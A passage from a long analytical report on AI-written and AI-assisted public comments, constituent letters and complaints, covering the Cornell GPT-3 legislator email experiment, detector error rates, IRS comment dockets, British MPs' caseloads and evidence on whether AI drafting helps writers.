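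- Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, estimate that AI generated over half of the Change.org petitions whose writers had access to the site's own AI tool in late 2023. Petitions became longer and more alike but drew no more support.

A fifth is a cautious guess for a docket made up mostly of individuals' comments. The true figure could easily be higher by now.

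### Counting the people wrongly flagged

If AI wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 comments in a docket and people wrote the rest, a detector that catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text would flag 1,800 AI comments and 80 human ones. About 4 percent of its flags would be wrong. The 1 percent rate is realistic for a good detector. When Pew Research Center applied Open Pangram to web pages from January 2021, before ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged 1.09 percent of those on .com addresses.

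That result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| AI comments in the docket | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | 1% | 80 | 4% |
| 200 | 90% | 1% | 98 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 55% | 12% | 960 | 47% |
| 2,000 | 22% | 5% | 400 | 48% |

In the second row the detector is just as good, but there is so little AI text that a third of the flags are wrong. The third row uses rounded error rates from Janga and Zhan's simulation of 50-token passages with a threshold set at 200 tokens. The fourth uses Binoculars' results on real 50-token passages after Janga and Zhan reset the threshold for that length. Resetting it spares 560 people a false flag, but nearly half of the flags are still wrong because the detector now finds so little AI text.

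The errors would probably also be uneven. If the detector is less accurate on non-native English, the 80 people in the first row will include a disproportionate number of immigrants. On an immigration rule, those may be the commenters who know the most about the subject.

### What a correct flag leaves unknown

All 1,800 of the correctly flagged comments in the first row could come from real people who told an assistant what they thought, read the draft and sent it, or from one contractor with a list of names. Even a more accurate detector could not distinguish these cases, because it analyzes only the text, which can be identical in both, as it was in the two versions of the letter about the dialysis clinic.

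Even a perfect detector of AI wording would not catch every fake comment. It would have cleared the 2017 fakes, and it would clear a comment from someone who had no opinion on the matter but agreed to send it for a gift card.

Weiss mostly proposed checks on the sender. He recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and suggested that the site send a code to the commenter's email address or phone. A bill now in Congress also provides for human verification at submission. These checks make a script like Weiss's harder to run, but a person can still solve the puzzle and enter a stranger's name, and a well-funded campaign can set up as many email addresses as it needs. The code would still give the agency a working address, so staff could ask a sample of commenters whether they sent their comments and agree with them.

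## The Cornell experiment on state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested machine-written mail on working politicians, whereas the people who failed to spot Weiss's bot were strangers doing a small paid task. During 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,100 state legislators across the United States. Students wrote some of the emails, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the others. The legislators answered 17.3 percent of the students' emails and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, according to the university's article *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023).

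Kreps and Kriner published their results in the journal New Media & Society in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Because no constituent wrote any of the emails, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the claim in some of the coverage that politicians can't tell a chatbot from a constituent.

### The letters and the mailing

The emails covered six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Undergraduates associated with the Cornell Political Union, a student-run group, wrote letters from the right and from the left. Kreps and Kriner gave GPT-3 twelve of these as examples, one for each side of each issue, and had it generate 100 letters per side per issue, or 1,200 in all. The request could be as short as "write a right-wing letter on gun control".

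*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner's summary for Brookings, prints the openings of two letters against gun control, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3. The human writer is appalled by a news interview about school shootings and implores the legislator to protect gun owners. GPT-3's letter opens by wishing the legislator well, offers thanks for their work "in this time of national turmoil", and mentions the pandemic before turning to the Second Amendment. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, by a former member of Congress, prints the same two paragraphs with the human and AI labels swapped, presumably through an editing mistake.

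According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023), the researchers made up the senders, combining common first names from the Social Security Administration with common surnames from the Census Bureau. They also phoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email arrived each week, so that they could choose a pace that would not look like spam. A program then sent one email every other day, alternating between ones written by students and ones written by GPT-3. Each legislator received four or five emails with a random mix of political slants, and on average half were by GPT-3.

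### The size of the gap

The overall gap of 1.9 percentage points is statistically significant. If the emails were split evenly between the two kinds of writer, its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly

$$1.9 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.173 \times 0.827}{16{,}199} + \frac{0.154 \times 0.846}{16{,}199}} \approx 1.9 \pm 0.8$$

or 1.1 to 2.7 points. GPT-3 really did do worse than the students, but a forger could live with that. It received about 11 percent fewer replies per letter, and someone whose letters cost almost nothing can make up the difference by sending a few more.

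The gap in reply rates varied by issue. Brookings reports virtually identical rates on gun control and health policy. On education, GPT-3's letters got more replies, though the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, its reply rates were about 4 points lower. These results are consistent with the overall gap of about 2 points, since the gap was near zero on the other three issues.

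Kreps and Kriner describe the rates on those three issues as "only 4% lower", which makes the gap sound smaller than it is. If the students' letters on taxes drew replies at about the same rate as their letters overall, a 4-point gap means GPT-3's letters drew nearly a quarter fewer replies.

The results for single issues are also less certain. Each issue had only about 2,700 emails of each kind, so the margin of error on each gap is about 2 points either way. There could therefore be a real gap of a point or more on gun control, where the response rates were "virtually identical." It isn't clear why GPT-3 did better on health policy than on taxes, but differences among the student writers may be the reason. If only a few student-written letters about taxes went out and one was unusually good, GPT-3 would look worse on taxes even if its own letters were just as good as on other issues.

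### Why the researchers counted replies

Asking legislators whether they believed an email would have revealed the experiment, so Kreps and Kriner borrowed their measure from audit studies, in which researchers send matched messages that differ in one respect and compare how recipients treat them. To look for discrimination, researchers have emailed legislators under Hispanic, Black or Muslim aliases and compared response rates, the share of messages that receive a reply.

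The method was well established by 2020. Costa's *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (2017) had already combined the results of such experiments in a first meta-analysis. Researchers still use the method. For *Legislator Responsiveness to Racialized Constituencies in Mexico* (2025), Múzquiz and Alcocer emailed all 626 Mexican federal legislators in the names of simulated Indigenous, Mestiza and European-White constituents. For *Politicians’ email communication with voters* (2025), Köhler and May wrote to 1,554 candidates for the German parliament, posing as high-school students about to vote for the first time.

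Replying is a real action that takes an official some time, and the absence of a reply is also data. But replies are a limited measure, because audit studies test only whether policymakers respond "in a literal way" (Schakel et al., 2024). Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator would not answer a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical, so similar response rates would suggest that the two kinds of letter were similarly credible.

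Discrimination audits send letters that are identical except for the sender's name and look for a difference in replies. The Cornell experiment instead varied the whole text, and its main finding is that response rates differed only slightly. That small difference is evidence about the letters' credibility only if staff would have replied less often to letters they recognised as fake.

A third group of emails, clumsy enough for anyone to recognise as automated, would have tested whether a reply meant that the legislator's office thought a person had written the email. If legislators had answered 3 percent of the clumsy emails, the 15.4 percent reply rate for GPT-3's emails would be strong evidence that they were taken for human writing. If legislators had answered 14 percent, the result would mostly mean that some offices answer every email.

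Some offices probably answer nearly everything, given how much mail gets a stock reply. Automatic acknowledgements go to emails by students and GPT-3 alike, so counting them makes the two reply rates look more similar. Suppose that 8 percent of all the emails had triggered one. Without those acknowledgements, the reply rates would be 9.3 percent for the students and 7.4 percent for GPT-3, which is 20 percent lower instead of 11. Standard letters that staff choose after reading the subject line have much the same effect, as do replies drafted by AI.

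### Replies, belief and influence

More than four in five of the students' emails got no reply, probably in large part because legislators lacked time. Some of the legislators who replied had doubts about the sender. One GPT-3 letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. According to Gothamist, a conservative legislator agreed with the letter's position on the Second Amendment, but asked whether Rebecca was the writer's real name and requested a meeting in person. In a count of replies, this is equal to the warm reply sent to "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old girl whose friend had had an abortion. The legislator who answered Margaret thanked her by name for urging wider access to reproductive health care, and most likely believed she existed.

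A bigger difficulty is that the "human" letters were also fake. The students did not live in the districts they wrote to, and their letters went out under invented names. An office that checked addresses would have rejected both kinds. The two kinds of email differed on only the first of the four questions to ask about any message, which is who wrote the words. In both cases, nobody named as the sender had agreed to send the email or held the views in it, and the recipients did not know where it came from.

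This makes the experiment a fairly clean comparison of two ways to fake a constituent letter, and GPT-3's letters were answered nearly as often as those by politically engaged undergraduates. Real constituents might have received many more replies than either, because they have addresses, local knowledge and sometimes a history with the office. The experiment doesn't show whether legislators distinguish AI text from real constituents' mail.

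Students are still a sensible baseline for the danger that worried Kreps and Kriner. Before language models, anyone who wanted thousands of varied letters had to pay people to write them or settle for a template like those used in 2017.

The experiment was not designed to measure whether the letters influenced anyone. Each legislator received a handful of emails that leaned left or right at random, so any pressure would have tended to cancel out. The researchers also counted replies and did not track votes.

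A letter can have influence without getting a reply. The former congressman who wrote The New Republic's article recalls that his briefing memos usually included a tally of constituent emails and calls about an upcoming vote. That tally can include emails the office never answered, and a polite reply can come from an office that has already made up its mind. The tally is probably more useful than a reply to someone trying to fake public opinion, so the response rate could understate the risk as easily as overstate it.

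Convincing text does not guarantee results, either. The Change.org petitions gained no extra support from the site's AI tool, even though Corpus and colleagues found that raters gave them an average of 3.12 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.46 for earlier ones. Petitions ask the public for signatures, so they are only loosely comparable to letters to officials, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a well-written letter will work.

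### What made legislators suspicious

All the legislators received an explanation after the experiment, according to The New Republic, and several wrote back to describe what had put them off. Some disregarded any email whose writer did not identify as a local constituent. Others knew their districts so well that an unfamiliar name was enough to put them off. One legislator from a less affluent district said that constituents there "write like they talk" and reported treating the more formal letters as spam or as mail from outside the district.

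Brookings adds that GPT-3's letters could be bland, repetitive or factually wrong, and that some were politically inconsistent. Its example of inconsistency is a letter in which a rifle owner and hunter argues that owning a firearm is a constitutional right, but that argument seems consistent with owning a rifle and hunting.

These accounts come from the few legislators who chose to write in after learning about the test. People who have just discovered that a university fooled their colleagues have some reason to remember being suspicious. The clues, such as an unfamiliar name, would also have counted against the students' letters. They help explain why both response rates were low, but do less to explain why the rate for GPT-3's letters was lower.

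A determined forger could get around most of these clues. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told Gothamist that a malicious sender could take names from a voter or marketing database, and those names would pass an address check. Kreps and Kriner expect local clues to help members of Congress less, because they can't know their constituents as well as a state legislator with a small district can. Current AI assistants rarely make mistakes like the one about Rebecca, and they can mention the right bridge or hospital if the user names it.

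Judging letters by their formality also has the same drawback as detection software, because it flags honest people who asked an AI assistant to tidy their writing.

Newer models write much better than GPT-3 did, so the gap in response rates between AI and student letters would probably be smaller today, or might favour the AI. Legislators also had little reason in 2020 to suspect that a language model was writing to them, and now they have plenty. If offices have become warier of all email from strangers, response rates to both kinds of letter could have fallen.

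Kriner expects legislators to rely more on district polls and town meetings as fake mail gets easier to produce. Many state legislators can't afford polls, and town meetings favour people who are free to attend. Kreps was calmer about the change and told Blackwood that moving from paper letters to email was a bigger step than going from online templates to GPT-3.

### Using officials' time without their consent

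Daniel Linville, who chairs the Technology and Infrastructure Committee of the West Virginia House of Delegates, was one of the recipients. In *There probably needs to be a law*, Erickson sets out Linville's objections. State legislators often share a small staff or have none, and many have another job, so time spent on invented constituents left less for real ones. Linville also said he could not get the researchers to answer his questions. Erickson calls the recipients "victims" and thinks a law may be needed to discourage activist groups from doing the same thing.

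The column wrongly describes all the messages as AI-generated, but that hardly affects Erickson's complaint, because a fictitious letter wastes as much time when a student writes it as when GPT-3 does. Erickson objects to inventing people but accepts ghostwriting. He drafts emails for listeners to his radio show, on the condition that real constituents send them to their own legislators using their own details.

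Kreps and Kriner defend the study by citing the need for it and the precautions they took. They thought it was urgent after Russian interference in the 2016 election and the fake net neutrality comments of 2017. In their paper, they acknowledge the ethical worries about deception, and the university put the design through an extra review. They also told legislators what they had done, although Gothamist reports only that they contacted some, which may be why Erickson assumed that many still didn't know. These points don't address Linville's complaint about the lack of a reply.

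Campbell and Bolet (2021) wrote in *Measuring MPs' responsiveness* about the public fallout from their email experiment on British MPs. They consider such studies justified if the research is important, other methods are inadequate, and the burden on politicians and staff is minimal.

The Cornell experiment easily meets the first condition. It has a reasonable case for meeting the second, because a warning could have made staff more watchful than usual, as it could have in Weiss's test. However, researchers can get consent and still keep the timing a surprise. Offices could agree to receive a few test letters during the coming year, much as companies send employees fake phishing emails. The offices that volunteered might be more alert than average, but none would spend time on a fictitious constituent without having agreed to that risk.

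Response rates of 17.3 and 15.4 percent imply about 5,300 replies. If each took ten minutes, replying would have taken nearly 900 hours in total, though only about seven minutes per legislator, not counting time spent reading the 27,000 unanswered emails.

A smaller study could have found the main result, since about 11,000 emails would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall gap of 2 points. The additional emails helped with the comparison between issues, but detecting a 2-point gap on every issue with the same reliability would have taken about 64,000. Kreps and Kriner did not know the size of the gap in advance, which is a fair reason for using a larger sample.

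The experiment may also have harmed real constituents. A legislator who learns that students and a language model made up some of the year's most personal letters has a reason to trust the next one less. The experiment did not measure whether this happened.

### Later work on how officials react

No one appears to have published a replication of the Cornell experiment, or an experiment measuring what legislators do with a letter when told that AI wrote it. The closest later study, Zhang and Nie's *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens* (2025), surveyed civil servants in China. Zhang and Nie took 20 real messages from a national website where citizens write to local officials. They had GPT-4o make the messages clearer, shorter and politer, instructing it to soften emotional or accusatory language. Then 214 civil servants each rated three original and three reworded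 messages on five-point scales.

The civil servants rated the reworded messages about half a point higher for politeness and 0.39 higher for respectfulness. The gains in clarity and ease of reply were smaller, at about 0.15 and 0.13. Perceived urgency fell by an average of only 0.07, although Zhang and Nie had expected softer wording to hide how urgent a problem was. The amount of empathy a reply seemed to need fell by 0.11. Neither drop was statistically significant.

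This study covers the case that Kreps and Kriner left out, in which a real person has a real problem and AI only changes the wording. Civil servants found the AI-edited messages a little easier to deal with, and the politer tone did not clearly make the problems look less pressing. But they were rating messages in a survey, and a slightly higher score for ease of reply may not lead to more replies. The study also compared two versions of the text without testing whether civil servants reacted differently when they knew that AI had changed it.

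*The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned experiment that would tell some American adults how language models can be used in political communication, then ask whether emailing a representative still seems effective. If people expect offices to discount email, some may stop writing. The experiment would not test whether offices actually discount it.

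Most of the evidence about officials who suspect AI comes from personal accounts. In the essay *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe, an elected representative, complains that anyone can now generate a 2,500-word rebuttal in thirty seconds that takes a conscientious legislator hours to answer. McCabe says the signs are easy to spot, such as evenly balanced paragraphs, long lists of numbered demands, and a style that doesn't match the named writer's background. McCabe promises to keep answering serious questions, including from opponents, but refuses to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine engagement.

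The complaint about time is convincing, because an exchange can't go on for long when one side spends seconds on it and the other spends hours. The claim about spotting AI is harder to trust. McCabe notices the AI-written letters that look machine-written but never learns of those that don't, so the method will seem reliable however many it misses.

McCabe does not object to people using AI for research or to tighten a draft, and asks constituents for their "actual thoughts, in your own words". Many people who write with an AI assistant can offer their actual thoughts, but not in their own words.

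## AI-assisted writing by real people: US tax comments and British MPs' inboxes

Most people who ask an assistant for help with a letter are real, unlike Weiss's commenters and the constituents in the Cornell experiment. They usually want something from the office they write to, such as a change to a tax rule or help with a late benefit payment. Officials in the United States and Britain report that these letters are making their work harder, but some of the writers are probably getting results they would not have got in their own words.

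### Comments on the digital-asset rule

In August 2023 the Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed a rule requiring brokers to report their customers' sales of cryptocurrency and other digital assets, much as stockbrokers already report sales of shares. According to GAO, Regulations.gov lists 44,821 comments on the proposal, about four times the highest number for any of the ten tax rules that GAO picked at random. The site also shows a total of 125,070 for the whole docket, but that figure may include attachments.

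Some commenters told the IRS that they had used AI. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear. IRS officials believe that AI increased both the number of comments and the work of reading them, but they can't identify AI-assisted comments, so nobody knows how many there were. The size of a docket is poor evidence of AI use. For example, a proposal on a tax credit for clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members ordinary templates.

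Some commenters disclosed that they had used AI, which senders rarely do. Their disclosures didn't help officials much with the rest of the docket, since a comment without one could still be AI-assisted.

The IRS has software, bought for litigation, that finds duplicate and near-duplicate comments. On the digital-asset docket, it helped staff spot duplicates and sort comments by how far they responded to the proposal. Officials have used it on only about five proposed tax rules. They reserve it for rules they expect someone to challenge in court, and even then they sometimes find it quicker to work by hand, because somebody has to upload the comments and set up accounts. The software is also much less useful when an AI assistant has worded each comment differently.

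Varied wording adds more work in reading comments than in answering them. An agency can answer 5,000 comments that make the same point with one paragraph in the final rule, however they are worded. But someone has to read them all first to find out whether any of them makes another point. At two minutes each, that takes about 167 hours. If the comments were copies of a template, reading it would take two minutes, and confirming that the other 4,999 matched would take a few seconds.

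IRS officials told GAO that they had enough staff at the time and that the volume of comments did not substantially alter the timetable for either rule. The IRS issued the digital-asset rule in two parts, in July and December 2024, and the hydrogen rule in January 2025. Congress cancelled the December part in the spring of 2025. The IRS's experience is only moderately reassuring, because far fewer people used AI assistants when the comments arrived than do now.

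GAO recommended that the IRS establish policies for identifying, documenting and dealing with mass comments, including those written with AI. Treasury disagreed, saying its existing guidelines reflect extensive experience with mass comments and are deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject, and still lists the recommendation as open. A bill now in Congress would require agencies to have policies on such comments.

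Treasury has a point that its staff managed without a written policy, but much of their experience must have been with templates, which are easier to handle. GAO's recommendation would be hard to carry out because the IRS can't write a procedure for comments it can't identify, and the detectors it might buy make too many mistakes on short texts. A policy for comments that make the same point would be more useful, because it would work whether people or software wrote them.

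GAO also cites the Administrative Conference's advice that agencies post one representative copy of identical comments, or report how many identical or substantively identical comments they received. This could reassure people who fear that spam will bury their comments. Posting one copy works only if the comments are identical, which AI drafting makes less common. Agencies could still count comments that are identical in substance, but they would have to do the reading they hoped to avoid.

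### AI-assisted mail in Britain

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office involve some form of AI. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* repeats the figure and quotes Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker in the office: "It started as a trickle in 2024 and now it's an onslaught." Wickens says this correspondence adds time to the team's work on complaints and requests. The Guardian also found AI-related material reaching local authorities, lawyers and schools.

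The estimate comes from one MP's office out of 650, and EconoTimes does not explain how the staff made it. If they judged by style, it can only be rough. Still, a figure of about half is believable, given that Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, cites a survey in which 63 percent of the British population had used ChatGPT or a competitor by May 2026.

In *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*, Thomas (2026) reports a similar problem at Newport City Council in Wales, where a growing number of AI-assisted comments and complaints could obscure important issues and increase the workload.

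The number of letters that MPs and peers send to the British government does not yet show a clear rise. Public Digital (2026), a consultancy, cites Cabinet Office data showing about 206,000 letters in 2023, 130,000 in 2024 and 181,927 in 2025, many of them forwarded from constituents. The 2025 total was 40 percent higher than in 2024 but 12 percent lower than in 2023, when fewer people used AI. The 2024 general election, which closed Parliament for several weeks, may explain part of the dip. The figures would also miss much of any surge in constituents' emails, because MPs' offices answer many of those emails themselves. Public Digital expects that AI could increase the total dramatically.

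Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They use "agentic flooding" to mean an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. Among 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, they found 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source had attributed such a surge to AI. One is the local plan consultation, in which British councils ask residents about future building.

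Officials in these cases complained more about the complexity of requests than about their number. Requests had become more complex in 76 of the 84 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In the German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The word "agentic" slightly overstates what the evidence shows, because in nearly all the cases people used AI to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

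Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges. They looked for services where somebody had already blamed AI, so their collection can't show how common the problem is, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT came out. *Casework Crisis* (Lilly, 2026) describes another pressure on British MPs' offices, a growth in constituents' individual cases that is stopping MPs from doing the rest of their job. AI has very likely made letters longer, but it is much less certain how much of the increase in their number is due to AI.

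Longer letters can also contain claims that the sender does not understand. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for help with a damp flat, and the draft accuses the council of breaching three statutes and demands a reply within 14 days. The damp is real, and the tenant has agreed to send the letter but does not know whether the statutes apply, so the letter lacks fidelity. A caseworker now has to check three legal claims before dealing with the damp. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such errors could produce large numbers of complex but incorrect applications.

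### What effort tells an office

An invented example makes it possible to work out how much an office loses when a long personal letter no longer takes much effort.

A hospital plans to close a clinic, and 10,000 constituents would like it to stay open. Of these, 100 depend on it and would each spend up to two hours on a letter to their MP. Another 900 would spend up to 20 minutes, and the other 9,000 up to two. A personal letter takes most people an hour, but 40 of the 100 find writing so difficult that it would take them three. A form letter or one written by an AI assistant takes a minute. Each person writes if the letter takes no longer than they are willing to spend. Schmitz and colleagues note that individuals rarely behave this neatly, but that such models often describe whole populations well.

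| | Personal letters only | Personal or form letters | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters that look personal | 60 | 60 | 10,000 |
| Of these, from people who depend on the clinic | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Form letters | 0 | 9,940 | 0 |
| Of these, from people who depend on the clinic | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the writer of a personal-looking letter depends on the clinic:

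$$P(\text{depends}\mid\text{letter})=\frac{P(\text{letter}\mid\text{depends})\times P(\text{depends})}{P(\text{letter})}$$

People who depend on the clinic make up 1 percent of its supporters. When a letter takes an hour, 60 percent of them write, and 0.6 percent of all supporters write. The probability that a letter's writer depends on the clinic is then 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.006, which is 1. When a letter takes a minute, every supporter writes, and the probability is 1 × 0.01 / 1, or 1 percent. The office would have guessed the same before opening the letter, so it learns nothing more from the letter about how strongly the writer feels.

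AI-drafted letters do show the office that the clinic has wide support. If it had received only personal letters, it would not have known about the other 9,940 supporters. But form letters already provided that information, and staff could easily separate them from the 60 personal ones. With AI drafting, all 10,000 look personal. Staff who still assume that a personal letter takes an hour will conclude that 10,000 people feel strongly, when only 100 do. If they instead assume that every letter took one click, they will overlook the 100.

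Whether someone spent an hour on a letter always depended on their fluency and free time as well as how strongly they felt. The 40 people who struggled with writing depended on the clinic as much as the other 60, but the office would have received no personal letter from them.

The example exaggerates how many people write. If only one in ten of those willing to write does so, all the totals fall to a tenth, but the proportions stay the same. The example also applies mainly to letters about policy. A caseworker chasing a late payment needs the claimant's dates and reference number, not a measure of how strongly the claimant feels. Agencies reading comments on a rule also want information more than strength of feeling, which may be one reason the IRS suffered less than its critics feared.

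Recipients seem to judge senders by effort. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, a 2026 study, reviews experiments in which people trusted a sender less after learning that AI had helped, because they took the help as a sign of low effort and insincerity. In the clinic example, recipients who reasoned this way would be right that nearly every letter took little effort, but wrong to doubt the sincerity of the 40 people who had no other practical way to write one.

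Officials can make it harder again for people to contact them. Governments added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Japanese authorities, for example, used internet addresses to block submissions to an energy policy consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Such measures are quick to introduce, but fees and in-person appointments deter poor and vulnerable people most. An MP who counted only the constituents who came to a face-to-face meeting would learn who cared enough to attend but miss those who were at work or looking after a parent.

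Phoning a sample of the writers puts the work on the office instead. If staff called 300 of the 10,000 people who wrote about the clinic, they would expect to reach about three who depended on it. That estimate is rough, but it would show that the true number was much nearer 100 than 10,000.

### People who find writing difficult

Freedman argues that modern states make many processes hard to use, often deliberately, because this limits demand. The difficulty doesn't necessarily keep out the people with the weakest claims. Making contact easier raised demand long before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where an app for requesting city services led to 33 percent more reports. More reports mean more work for a city, but they also help it find more problems, such as broken streetlights.

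The best evidence that AI helps people who struggle with writing comes from consumer complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies, which decide whether to offer relief such as a refund or correction. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written if a detector scored it at 99 percent or more. The monthly share of AI-written complaints reached 9.8 percent after ChatGPT's release. It rose first in areas where more residents speak a language other than English at home, and later evened out.

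Companies gave relief in 49.3 percent of the likely AI complaints and 39.9 percent of the likely human ones. People who use AI may differ in other ways, for example by having better cases, so Shin and colleagues used internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home in each complainant's area, both of which predict AI use. If neither affects the company's decision in any other way, they can help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of who uses it. Shin and colleagues estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9. People who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief also appeared more likely to use AI.

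To test this assumption, Shin and colleagues looked at 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found no significant relationship between the two area measures and relief. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because those areas may have changed in other ways after 2022. The estimates are almost identical whichever measure they use. The result could be reliable, or the area measures could contribute little, so that the estimate still depends mainly on comparing individual complaints.

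Three experiments with 1,010 participants in total give stronger evidence about the cause. In the first, people read a complaint and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. They saw either the original or a version that ChatGPT had edited to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Editing raised the rating by about 0.31 points. Among people who had worked in finance, the effect was 0.32. When the two versions were equally long, the effect fell to 0.17, so some of the benefit may have come from length.

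These effects are modest, but in a pilot study, real complaints that had won money scored only about 0.53 points higher than those that had not. Editing the wording therefore raised scores by between a third and three-fifths of that gap.

Companies should ideally treat complaints with the same facts alike, however well they are written. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether they do. They also propose building AI help into the complaint form, so that people don't need to know how to use an assistant. If everyone used it, AI might no longer give some complainants much advantage over others, and people who write badly might be at much less of a disadvantage. The complaints data can't show whether companies will become more sceptical as polished complaints become normal, or whether the AI-written complaints were accurate.

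Schmitz and colleagues, however, found no evidence that AI had raised claimants' chances of success in the German social courts, even though more people were bringing claims. The study of Change.org found no increase in support for petitions either. Clearer writing can plausibly help with a complaint to a bank or an MP's casework, where one person has a problem and the reader has the power to fix it. A letter about national policy is more like a petition, because its effect depends on many other people and on what the politician already thinks.

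Writing is also only one obstacle. Researchers whose early survey work is on Purdue University's website conclude that politics remains out of reach for many people who have historically lacked a way to address politicians, even with supposedly easy-to-use AI tools.

### Officials who use AI to read and reply

Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases of flooding. For instance, British councils used them to analyse sentiment across large numbers of comments on local plans. Most of these tools handle a single step, and staff still do the rest.

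AI can save a lot of time on replies to constituents. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to act as legislators' staff and answer three emails each. A third wrote unaided, a third could ask GPT-3 for individual sentences, and a third could ask it for a full draft. The unaided group took 16.4 minutes on average, and the group with full drafts took 8.5. Sentence suggestions saved almost no time because people had to choose between them. Other participants judged the replies based on full drafts to be more helpful.

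The people given full drafts mostly accepted them. GPT-3 wrote about 76 percent of the text in their replies. They sent 31 of the 120 replies unchanged and discarded the draft entirely for only two. They were volunteers with an interest in politics. Real staff might check drafts more carefully because they answer to a legislator, or less carefully if they have a thousand emails waiting.

At the speeds in the experiment, replying individually to the 10,000 letters about the clinic would take about 910 hours by hand, or 470 with full drafts. Replying to the 60 personal letters by hand would have taken five and a half hours. Drafting tools roughly halve the work on each letter, which doesn't come close to offsetting a more than hundredfold increase in letters. An office would instead send one standard reply to all 10,000, as offices already do with campaigns. Casework needs individual replies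 because each problem is different, so the time saved by drafting tools matters more there.

Constituents may not object to AI drafts if somebody checks them. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) summarises two experiments by Kreps and a Cornell colleague, Maurice Jakesch, on how replies affect people's trust in a legislator. In the first, participants saw replies including a stock letter, some that a person had written with AI support or closely supervised, and some that AI had written alone. Some participants learned which replies involved AI. Stock letters did badly, while all the AI-assisted replies increased trust, especially those with more human involvement. The second experiment compared relevant AI drafts with irrelevant ones. Fu and colleagues, who include Kreps and Jakesch, cite earlier findings that poor AI text can damage constituents' trust.

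The GovLab concludes that AI increases trust because it makes replies more personal and responsive. But a stock letter is easy to improve on, and Kreps and Jakesch warn against overstating their results. Their participants judged replies in an experiment, whereas a real constituent may later learn that the legislator never saw the letter or that nothing came of it. The GovLab itself asks whether faster replies will make politicians more willing to listen. Neblo told Congress that automated responses are not satisfying constituents and that the problem starts with how citizens and officials see representation, before offices run short of capacity.

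Politicians who use AI for replies also risk criticism from people who use it themselves. In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026) mentions the British MP Mike Reader, whom critics attacked for using AI to help answer constituents, and complains of a double standard. The two uses differ somewhat, because a constituent who writes with AI is asking for attention, while an MP who replies with AI is implying that somebody gave it. That implication is true if a caseworker read the letter, decided what to do and checked the draft.

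IRS officials told GAO that before using AI to analyze comments, they would have to assess whether doing so satisfied the Administrative Procedure Act. Other IRS offices have discussed developing tools for this, but GAO found none for tax comments in the agency's inventory of AI systems in January 2026.

The answer may depend on what the software does. Suppose that 3,000 comments object to the cost of the digital-asset rule, and one of them also explains that a certain kind of wallet software never identifies its users. If the software only groups the comments and staff read them all, the agency has considered the point about wallets. If staff read only a summary about cost, they may miss it. The final rule would then leave the point unanswered, and someone could challenge the rule in court on that ground.

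GAO used a language model for a similar task in its own audit, to summarise the public's suggestions for the tax agencies' 2025–26 priorities. The model produced five themes, and GAO acknowledges that a different approach might have found more.

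## Disputed campaigns in Southern California and Washington State

Most people behind the AI-assisted mail in tax dockets and MPs' inboxes chose to write, but in two recent American disputes officials could not be sure that the named senders had. Southern California's air regulator received more than 20,000 emails against a plan to discourage gas heating, and Washington State's legislature logged record opposition to a tax on high incomes. In both places, people found their names on messages they said they had never sent, and supporters of the proposals suspected AI or bots. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the messages in either case, and most of the opposition in Washington seems to have been real.

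### The campaign against the gas appliance rules

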